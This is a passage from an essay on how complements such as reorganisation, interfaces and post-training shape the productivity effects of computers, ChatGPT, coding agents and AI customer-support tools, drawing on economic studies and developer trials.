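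Economists can remove part of this problem by comparing each firm with its own past, which cancels out anything about the firm that stays the same. Brynjolfsson and Hitt did this in *Information Technology as a Factor of Production* (1994) and found that fixed differences between firms could account for up to half of the gains earlier work had credited to computers. The 2003 study also compares firms with their own past, so these differences can't explain its result. An improvement in management could still distort it, for example if a new chief executive bought computers and cut waste in the same year. Brynjolfsson and Hitt partly address this concern by running the same analysis on research spending, which ambitious new managers might also raise. They found that its returns did not grow over longer periods.

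Other economists who looked for the combined effect found weaker evidence of it. *Productivity Effects of Organizational Change* covers 411 German firms that sold services to other businesses, some of which had introduced group work or removed layers of management. The gains from information technology were mostly larger in firms that had reorganised, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect, so the result is only weak evidence against a combined effect. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* tests the same idea, allowing for unobserved differences between workplaces, and concludes that computers and redesigned work may be either complements or substitutes.

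### How much investment went uncounted

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used their J-curve formula to estimate how much investment in new routines and training was missing from the statistics. They based the value created by each recorded dollar on earlier work, which found that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of stock-market value, give or take $4. Syverson (2022) explains in slides on the research that they used $10 for hardware. This implies that a firm buying a $1,000 computer also built up $9,000 of assets that were missing from its accounts.

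On this assumption, total factor productivity in 2016 was 3.7 percent higher than the official figures showed, because they left out investment linked to hardware. The error built up over almost 50 years, so it averaged less than 0.1 percentage points a year. By then it had begun to shrink, which means statisticians were overstating productivity growth.

The error for hardware and software together was much larger than for hardware alone. In the published paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. Hardware explains only a small part of this gap, so most of it must come from software.

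These estimates depend heavily on the share-price figure, and the J-curve is smaller if share prices overstate hidden assets. The slides list results for $5, $3 and $2 of value per dollar of hardware. At $2, each dollar of hardware comes with one dollar of hidden assets instead of nine, so the formula gives an error about one ninth as large, or roughly 0.4 percent in 2016.

Even the full estimate can't explain all of the slowdown after 2004. If output per hour had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, it would have been about 19 percent higher by 2016. A 15.9 percent error that built up over decades can explain only part of that gap, and the hardware component of the error has lately worked in the opposite direction. The comparison is rough, because output per hour and total factor productivity are different measures, but much of the slowdown was probably real.

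### Other explanations of the boom

One reply to Solow is that companies didn't have many computers yet. David and Wright quote estimates that computers supplied 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. If the stock of computers grew by 25 percent a year, that growth added 0.14 percent to equipment services in 1979 and about 3.5 percent in 1990. On this account, the effects were delayed mostly because companies had too few computers for them to be noticeable, and complements are not needed to explain the delay. But if computers only earned their cost, buying more of them would raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity. Returns well above cost, like those in the firm studies, need some other explanation. A lack of good uses may also have been one reason companies owned so few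 computers.

The economist Robert Gordon argued that the productivity gains came mainly from the companies that made computers. If computer makers account for 2 percent of the economy and their productivity grows by 25 percent a year, they add 0.5 percentage points to national productivity growth, even if no customer uses a computer well. Other industries benefit from cheaper machines, but by buying more equipment rather than using it better. If Gordon was right, the boom followed directly from better technology and had little to do with reorganisation in other industries.

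In a draft study by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, computers added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to firms' output growth before the productivity boom of the late 1990s. About 41 percent of the firms were in services. *Beyond Computation* concludes that the link between computers and productivity appeared in firms well before it appeared in national figures. But gains to firms don't have to add up to gains for the country. A shop that uses computers to win customers from a rival looks more productive, while the rival looks less so. The national gain could also be larger than the firms' own gains, since competitors copied Walmart's computerised supply chain and bank customers got most of the benefit of cash machines.

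National figures by industry did not quickly show whether the acceleration in productivity came from industries that made information technology or from those that used it. Fernald and Ramnath (2003), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, still described the question as unresolved in September 2003. The economist Arnold Harberger found that productivity gains in the 1970s and 1980s were concentrated in particular industries and had many unrelated causes, unlike the broad gains of the 1920s. In 1999, David and Wright, who cite his work, still saw a broad computer-driven surge as a prospect.

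Official statistics may have missed some of the benefit of computers. Service output is hard to measure, and the figures can easily miss a wider choice of products or a telephone line that takes airline bookings at night. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt asked information systems managers at large companies in 1997 why they invested in computers, the managers ranked better products and new customers above lower costs. If the statistics missed such gains in the 1980s, companies may have been using computers well some years before the boom, and the complements may have arrived earlier than the figures suggest. However, mismeasurement can explain the jump in growth after 1995 only if statisticians began missing much less of the gain at that point, because an error that stays the same size lowers measured growth by the same amount every year.

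The last explanation is that computers kept improving. Their quality-adjusted prices fell by 20 to 30 percent a year for several decades. At 25 percent a year, a company could buy about 75 times as much computing power for the same money in 1995 as in 1980. An electric motor of 1885 could already run a machine tool, but many things companies did with computers in the late 1990s would have been impossible or unaffordable fifteen years earlier. For the economy as a whole, cheaper computing could therefore explain much of the delay people attribute to slow reorganisation.

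Falling computer prices explain less about the differences between firms. Firms could all buy the same chips at similar prices, yet those that added more computers had larger productivity gains. Reorganisation may explain why these gains exceeded the cost of the machines. But companies had a reason to reorganise only once the machines could support the new way of working, and in the 1990s the improvements in computers and the reorganisation came too close together for national figures to separate their effects.

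## ChatGPT: a chat window on a language model

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, combined a new chat interface with a changed model. It looks like an easier case than the office computer because the people who built it said they had made little technical progress. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that it was not "a fundamentally more capable model" than the company's earlier ones. His colleague John Schulman said the models scored about the same on standard benchmarks but ChatGPT was easier to use. Many people concluded that ChatGPT was mainly a new interface on existing capability. If they were right, it would be strong evidence that complements determine when AI has its effects.

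### GPT-3 as a tool for developers

GPT-3 is a language model, trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering it to approved developers, who could call it from their own software. GPT-3 didn't reliably follow instructions, so to get a summary, a developer might supply several articles with their summaries, then a new article, and let it continue the pattern. By March 2021 developers had built more than 300 applications with it, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

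Few of these became real businesses. In Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive could remember only companies that sold copywriting. But he recalled that people loved talking to GPT-3 in the Playground, a web page for trying out the model, even though GPT-3 was "terrible at chat".

Altman expected some developer to turn this into a product. "The pieces were there for a while," he said in remarks reported by Tech Monitor. OpenAI's rules probably discouraged developers from doing so. Every application had to pass a review before launch, and OpenAI (2020) warned that open-ended applications, which let people generate almost any text from any prompt, were especially easy to misuse. A general chatbot is about as open-ended as an application can be. OpenAI also kept developers on a waiting list until November 2021. OpenAI, which owned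 the capability, was therefore partly responsible for the missing complement.

### InstructGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, the default for developers. An earlier version had been in testing for a year. One of OpenAI's examples shows why the tuning was needed. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, because a list of writing exercises is a plausible continuation of a writing exercise.

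*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to score answers. A one-point gap between two scores meant a 73 percent chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors.

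Raters preferred the tuned model's answers to the original GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons. The figure fell to 71 percent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples that helped it follow instructions, so prompting closed only part of the gap. Raters even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion.

The last result measures preference rather than capability. Customers mostly asked for writing and ideas, and for such requests people can prefer a model that follows instructions to one that knows more. Tuning also lowered scores on some academic tests, although the researchers found a way to reverse most of the drop. The test prompts came largely from people already using an early InstructGPT, which could have biased the comparison, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

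Training of this kind, done after a model's main training run, is called post-training, and it is hard to classify as either part of the model or a complement to it. It used about 2% as much computing as GPT-3's main training. OpenAI argued in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that so little training could teach the model few new skills, and that it mostly "unlocks" skills GPT-3 already had. For example, GPT-3 could answer a question about what a list in a piece of code was for, but it did so only about half the time. Otherwise it wrote something else, such as a set of multiple-choice options.

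On this view post-training is a cheap complement, but it changes the model itself, and anyone who uses the model gets the change without building anything. It roughly halved how often the model made things up when it was supposed to work only from a supplied text, from 41 to 21 percent, and most people would call that a better model. ChatGPT owed its success almost entirely to complements if post-training counts as one, but if post-training counts as part of the model, ChatGPT combined a gain in capability with the chat window.

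### What was new on 30 November 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3, in early 2022. To make ChatGPT, its staff tuned a GPT-3.5 model with the InstructGPT method and added conversations in which human trainers had played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI (2022) compared the two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described him as very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's noted that he had died in 1506. This is a single example chosen by the company, but Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, also told Heaven that the conversations had made a big difference.

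| Date | Change in the model | Change in the product |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3, trained to continue text | Access for approved developers |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, tuned on instructions and human ratings | Default model for developers, who no longer have to join a waiting list |
| During 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Versions available to developers |
| 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 tuned on conversations | Free web page for anyone, with follow-up questions and no programming |

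OpenAI expected little from the launch. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted in Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Altman later said that OpenAI had not expected a phenomenon until GPT-4, its next model (Business Today, 2023).

The quick success of ChatGPT, which was built on year-old technology, supports the interface explanation. So does Yann LeCun's claim, in Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*, that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar models. If LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was right, OpenAI's advantage was that it had released a good one to the public.

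But a chat window was not new either. Fedus thought the odds were against ChatGPT because so many people had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot. Those attempts failed despite having the interface, so the quality of the model must have mattered. Altman recalled that developers could build a business in only one category on GPT-3, but in perhaps eight on GPT-3.5. The models developers had used over the past year were also not quite the same as ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 model for developers was tuned on human-written examples and highly rated answers, and the one trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings came out only around the time of ChatGPT.

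ChatGPT's training, price and interface therefore all differed from those of the models most developers had been using. Nobody released the same model without the chat page, or the chat page with an untuned GPT-3, so we can't tell exactly how much each difference contributed to its success. That success probably required both a tuned model and a free, simple product. If so, the complement arrived quickly, less than a year after a good enough model existed, whereas factory owners waited decades for machine tools designed around electric motors. Once OpenAI decided to build a chatbot, it could borrow the conversational design of WebGPT, its earlier project that searched the internet and wrote answers.

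ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. It passed a billion that summer, though OpenAI had wanted to get there by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users as AI rivalry*). By December 2026 more than 1.2 billion people used it every week and over 100 million paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI improved both the model and the product during these years, so the growth is weak evidence about which of them attracted people.

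### Automatic model choice in August 2025

A change to ChatGPT in August 2025 gives a cleaner test. By then OpenAI also had reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They are slower and cost more to run, but they do better on hard questions. A user who wanted one had to choose it from a menu that included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a router, software that examines each question and sends it to either a fast model or a reasoning model.

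Three days after the launch, Altman reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users and from 7 percent to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) took this as a sign that few people had ever used the menu. For every 100 million free users active on a given day, at least six million more were getting answers from a reasoning model.

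The Plus figures are the better evidence that the interface had kept people from using the reasoning models, because those subscribers were already paying for the models and fewer than one in ten used them on a given day. The evidence is still imperfect, since GPT-5 was itself a new model and some people will have tried its reasoning version out of curiosity. OpenAI was also raising the limits on how much reasoning each user could have, as Dataconomy (2025) reported. But the router was broken for much of launch day, according to 9to5Mac (2025), which would have lowered the early figures.

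The figures measure how many people reached a reasoning model, not whether their answers improved. The router doesn't always choose well, and Zvi called it "okay but not great" in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. It also serves OpenAI's interests because, as SemiAnalysis pointed out, sending people to smaller models saves money. And 76 percent of Plus subscribers still didn't use a reasoning model on a given day, perhaps because their questions didn't need one. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings because it had seen that users preferred faster responses.

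### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on use. They used software to sort a sample of messages by topic and purpose, so that no person had to read them. According to Invezz (2025), the sample came from 1.5 million conversations, and 73 percent of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Work messages also grew, but more slowly. The largest topic was practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to questions and health advice, at 29 percent, followed by requests for information at 24 percent. At work, the most common use was writing.

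Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, which is how they got access to the data. The study covers only personal accounts, so it leaves out use through employers' plans and understates the share of use that is for work. No later study on this scale has replaced it. OpenAI's figures from November 2026, reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, suggest that everyday use has kept growing. People look things up on ChatGPT about a fifth as often as on Google and generate 1.5 billion images a week.

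A service can have this many users and barely affect economic statistics, because gross domestic product (GDP) mostly counts what people buy. If ChatGPT helps a parent explain fractions to a child, the family is better off but GDP doesn't change. If the parent then cancels a $50 lesson with a tutor, GDP falls by $50 unless the family spends the money on something else. Subscriptions do count, but if all 100 million paying users spent $20 a month, the total would be $24 billion a year, or about 0.02 percent of the world economy.

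The effect through work could be larger, but a rough calculation suggests that it was still small in mid-2025. People were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so the 27 percent that concerned work came to about 675 million. If each saved three minutes, the total would be 34 million hours a day, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 21 billion hours that the world's 3.5 billion or so workers put in. Output would rise by that much only if people spent the saved time on more work. The calculation leaves out company accounts and coding tools, where a single request can replace hours of work.

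## Coding agents and software developers

Language models first did long pieces of paid work in coding, which leaves a dated record that ChatGPT's conversations don't. A developer saves changes to a program in small bundles called commits. When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the commits and merge them into the main version. Occasionally the team packages that version as a release that people can install. Researchers can count all of these to see how much of a gain in writing code ends up as released software.

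### From finishing a line to finishing a task

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched its Copilot assistant in June 2022. It used the surrounding code and comments to suggest the next few lines, which the developer accepted or ignored. After ChatGPT appeared, developers also pasted code into a chat window and pasted the answers back into their editors. In September 2023 Copilot and Cursor, a code editor designed around AI, put the chat inside the editor, which gave the model access to the open files.

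Coding agents arrived in early 2025. A developer describes a task, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and uses the errors to try again. According to Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE*, the code editor Cursor made agent mode its default in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do the same work from the command line. In May 2025 GitHub added an agent that works unsupervised on a remote machine. A developer assigns it a task, and it returns a pull request.

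| Product | What the model can do | What the developer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Suggest the next lines | Plan, choose the files, accept or reject each suggestion, test |
| Chat in the editor | Explain code, draft longer passages | Put the draft in place, run it, report errors back |
| Supervised agent | Search, edit many files, run tests, retry | Describe the task, watch, approve the changes |
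| Autonomous agent | All of that, and open the pull request | Describe the task, review the result, release it |

Each of these products gave the model more access to the project and removed some of the developer's work. But the models improved over the same years, and an agent built on the 2022 model would have made too many mistakes to run unsupervised for long.

### The first trials

In the earliest experiment, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*) asked developers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster. The task suits such a tool unusually well because it is self-contained and thousands of examples of it exist.

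Company trials gave a more realistic figure. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer, and found that access to Copilot raised the number of tasks they completed by 26 percent. The gains varied by company, and *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which pull requests rose by 12.9 to 21.8 percent at Microsoft but by only 7.5 to 8.7 percent at Accenture. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. The companies got these gains without reorganising anything, as one would expect from a tool that only speeds up typing.

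METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a later trial of more advanced tools between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent (METR 2026). The 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that the developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. This is a reason for caution about surveys, the most common way of measuring developers' productivity.

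Inexperience with the tools may explain part of the slowdown. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was 38 percent faster with it, though one person's result is weak evidence. Another possible reason is that METR's participants used an agent with limited capabilities, and used it interactively, as *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper also describes a study of 19 developers using Cursor in which the main obstacle was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge. The agent succeeded more often when developers supplied that knowledge. Writing it down is a complement to coding agents, and developers who had worked on the same code for years had never needed to do it.

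### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference.

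METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where METR had forbidden it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

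Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32 percent. If the developer keeps two of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 20 percent, and if the developer keeps out all four, it falls to zero.

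*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, written by a participant in the first trial, also describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The first result may therefore have been too pessimistic as well, though probably by less, since METR found that the problem grew as developers came to expect more from AI. Time was also harder to record in the second trial because developers worked on other things while an agent ran. METR judges that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. It plans to try shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks.

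### Better models or better products

The returning developers went from slower to apparently faster in under a year. In that time they got better models, better agents and more practice, so their improvement can't be credited to any one of these. Other studies come closer to separating the effects of the three.

The most useful study is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active in the same week one year earlier. It uses the earlier year because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

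For line completion, commits settled about 36 percent higher and stayed flat for the rest of 2022. Copilot's underlying model did not change in those months, and its users got no more out of it with practice. For Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues looked only at developers who adopted it in its first three weeks. The effect on their commits fell after the initial enthusiasm, held steady under Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. The researchers conclude that better models, not practice, drove the increase.

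This is good evidence against the strong form of the complements argument, but it has limits. Line completion takes little learning, so a flat trend there doesn't show that practice is unimportant for agents. Anthropic also kept updating Claude Code itself, and the data include only about a month with Opus 4.5.

Evidence from Cursor suggests that practice and reorganisation matter, but take weeks. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a study of 500 companies by Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago. Between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the release of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, messages to Cursor per developer rose by 44 percent. Developers first gave the better models more work of the same difficulty, and started to set harder tasks only after four to six weeks. By the end of the period, their complex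 requests had grown by 68 percent, against 22 percent for simple ones. The number of messages measures use rather than output, and Cursor's product was also changing. Still, a lag of about a month is much shorter than the decades that factories needed.

Sarkar's earlier study looked at Cursor's decision to make the agent its default. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that companies merged 39 percent more pull requests, based on 24 organisations that used Cursor and eight similar ones that did not. Developers did not reverse more of the merged changes soon afterwards, and bug fixes made up a smaller share of the work. But the comparison group was small, and because it didn't use Cursor at all, the 39 percent may include some of the benefit of a good model as well as that of the agent.

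METR's first trial covered the same months and much the same tool, but found a slowdown. Both results can be right, because METR measured how long experts took on tasks they had already chosen, while Sarkar counted merged changes from all kinds of developers, who could pick different work once they had an agent.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) probably comes closest to separating the effect of the product from that of the model. It studies tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers who could start using Claude Code or GitHub's equivalent, Copilot CLI, and who already had Copilot in the editor, including an agent mode. Engineers who took up a command-line agent in the first full week of January 2026 then merged 24 percent more pull requests (range 14.5 to 33.7 percent) than expected from the record of colleagues who never did.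 Since those colleagues had AI too, access to a capable model can't by itself explain the difference.

Engineers chose whether to start using the tools, so some of the gain may be due to keener engineers adopting them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked this by analyzing the data as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, and found no effect. They also found that engineers merged 24.9 percent more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI but only 11.4 percent more in weeks when they used Claude Code, although developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code. Their possible explanations include that GitHub had fitted Copilot CLI to the way Microsoft works and that engineers used the two tools for different jobs. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI.

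Practitioners also disagree about how much of the late-2025 jump in coding agents' abilities came from the models alone. Willison (2026) thinks the models improved just enough to cross "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder problems became solvable. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, quotes him but credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". Models and harnesses are also becoming harder to separate. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor now trains its Composer model to suit its own agent.

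### How much of the extra code becomes software

Demirer and colleagues also measured output at every stage from lines of code to releases. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The column for autonomous agents counts only what the agents produced, as a share of the developer's earlier output.

| Stage | Line completion | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
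| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible |

Agents write longer code than people do, which inflates the first row. But the decline continues through the lower rows, where long-windedness makes no difference. The economists explain it with a version of the weak-links formula, applied to successive stages of one job. If output at one stage rises by a factor A while people put the same effort into the next stage, output at the next stage rises by

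(θA^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. The values that best fit line completion are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which turn the formula into (0.75A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Line completion made A equal to 3.28 for lines of code. The formula then predicts 54 percent more files, and applying it four more times predicts 9 percent more releases, close to the measured 10.

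With infinite A, the formula gives 59 percent more files and 9.5 percent more releases. A tool that only wrote code, even instantly and without limit, would therefore add almost nothing to what line completion had already achieved. Supervised agents doubled the gain in releases because they also did some of the work at later stages, as in the last row of the five-step example. They raised the numbers of files, commits and pull requests far beyond what the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code.

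These estimates cover only public projects, and the release figures leave out developers who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption. The 20 percent figure is an average across tools with very different results. Claude Code users made 29 percent more releases, while the increases were about 1 percent for users of Copilot's supervised agent and zero for Codex users. People may also adopt a tool just as they are starting a busy period. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23 percent more commits months later, so perhaps a fifth of the supervised agents' effect on commits has nothing to do with AI.

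Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. But total use of each month's new releases during their first three months stayed flat for iPhone and Android apps and fell for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

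The additional apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. In the second case, the missing complement is customers' attention, which a better coding model won't supply. The study's data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where developers don't have to find an audience.

### Review becomes the queue

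Inside a company, reviewers must check the extra code before it is merged. Suppose a team opens 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 25. If agents double the number opened to 40, the team merges 25 a week, a gain of 25 percent, and the queue grows by 15 a week. After eight weeks, 120 changes are waiting, nearly five weeks' work for the reviewers. Even faster agents would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of changes merged.

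Figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, show signs of this. Dubach reports that in June 2025, among more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests but completed only 21 percent more tasks. Their pull requests were 154 percent larger, reviews took 91 percent longer and bugs rose by 9 percent. The gap between merged pull requests and completed tasks is also a reason to be careful with the many studies that count merged pull requests, including Microsoft's. Pull requests have kept growing, and Cursor says that the median size among its users more than doubled during the first months of 2026.

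Poorly checked code can also slow a team down later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Development sped up at first, but the gain had disappeared by the third month. Code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic code checkers rose and stayed high. The researchers found that both contributed heavily to the later slowdown.

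At Microsoft the gain lasted. It was 29 percent in February 2026 and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues think newer agents may be better than the Cursor of 2024 and 2025. They also note that an average over projects falls as less enthusiastic people start using a tool, whereas they followed the same engineers throughout. But they did not measure quality, and four months may be too short for messy code to cause problems.

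Reviewers have become used to agents' work. According to Amplifying, which tracks public GitHub projects, people merged 72.7 percent of the 858,450 pull requests that Cursor's background agent opened between late August and mid-October 2026. In a small project, the person who merges a change may also have requested it, so not all of these pull requests had an independent reviewer.

Researchers still have no agreed way to measure how coding assistants affect productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research on these assistants, with a typical study using about five. They conclude that the assistants can help but that no simple figure holds across settings.

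### How software companies changed their own work

AI companies have begun to change how they organise programming, though most of the accounts come from firms with a commercial interest in AI. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Schmidt, an engineer at Cursor, says his team holds few regular meetings. Before he touches shared code, an agent reads his teammates' recent commits and warns him of conflicts, so nobody has to stop work to ask. The team has also taken up rewrites that it had shelved because no one could justify spending weeks on them.

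Developers' requests to Cursor have moved in the same direction. In the study of 500 companies, requests about documentation rose by 62 percent, system design by 52 percent and code review by 51 percent, compared with 15 percent for the look of a page or screen. Developers appear to be asking the models to help with the checking and coordination that faster coding has made scarce. If the models become good enough at this, they will shorten the queue without any company redesigning its reviews.

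Some firms have built their own tools for the queue. Salesforce has 30,000 engineers whose changes can break one another's tests, and finding the cause of a failure often took someone several hours. A team there used Cursor to build an agent that does this. The team finished in four to six weeks and says the job would otherwise have taken months. Coding agents are unusual among the technologies considered so far because developers can use them to build the tools that complement them.

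Teams and work habits change more slowly. Demirer suggests, according to MIT Sloan, that companies use smaller teams and move staff to the later stages of development, where work now piles up. At Microsoft, whether engineers tried Copilot CLI depended mostly on the people around them. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it as when none did. Similar people tend to work together, which may explain part of this. But everyone in the comparison had access to the tool from the same date, and many still waited until they had seen a colleague use it.

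## AI inside firms and in national statistics since 2022

Customer support is one of the few jobs that leave as clear a record of output as programming. For *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a large software company who answered customers' questions by text chat. The company added an AI assistant to the chat software. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents, so agents didn't have to write a prompt or open another program. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them.

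*Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reports that an AI assistant raised the number of issues support agents resolved per hour by 14 percent on average. Novices and low-skilled agents gained 35 percent, while the most experienced agents gained little or nothing. This is probably because the assistant had learned from the company's own conversations and passed on what its best agents already did.

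The company introduced the assistant before ChatGPT existed, using a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. To get the gain, it needed to tune the model on support conversations and show the suggestions on agents' screens. Agents kept the same jobs, and the gain did not require a better model.

A 14 percent rise in the agents' productivity cuts their employer's costs by a much smaller percentage. If customers ask the same number of questions, the agents need about 12 percent fewer hours to answer them. If support staff make up 5 percent of the company's costs, its total costs fall by about 0.6 percent.

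The gain also depends on whether the model can do the task. In another experiment that Hazan describes, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did tasks with or without GPT-4. On tasks the model could handle, those with GPT-4 worked 25 percent faster and produced better work. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct answer. A better model might have prevented some of these errors, while a better interface would have done little.

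### Showing start-ups how others had reorganised

Unlike the previous two experiments, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested workflow redesign. It studied 515 start-ups in an online training programme run by the business school INSEAD, randomly assigning 255 to learn how other companies had reorganised their work around AI and using the other 260 as a control group.

In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau describes an experiment with two groups of start-ups. Every start-up received about $25,000 in credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google, plus three hours of technical training a week. The groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The control group studied standard topics such as how to test a business idea, while the other group studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI, with diagrams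 of the process before and after.

Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes four of these companies. One, FazeShift, collects payments from other businesses' customers. That work usually takes eight steps, with a clerk copying data between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website. FazeShift had AI do the whole sequence and left only the exceptions to people.

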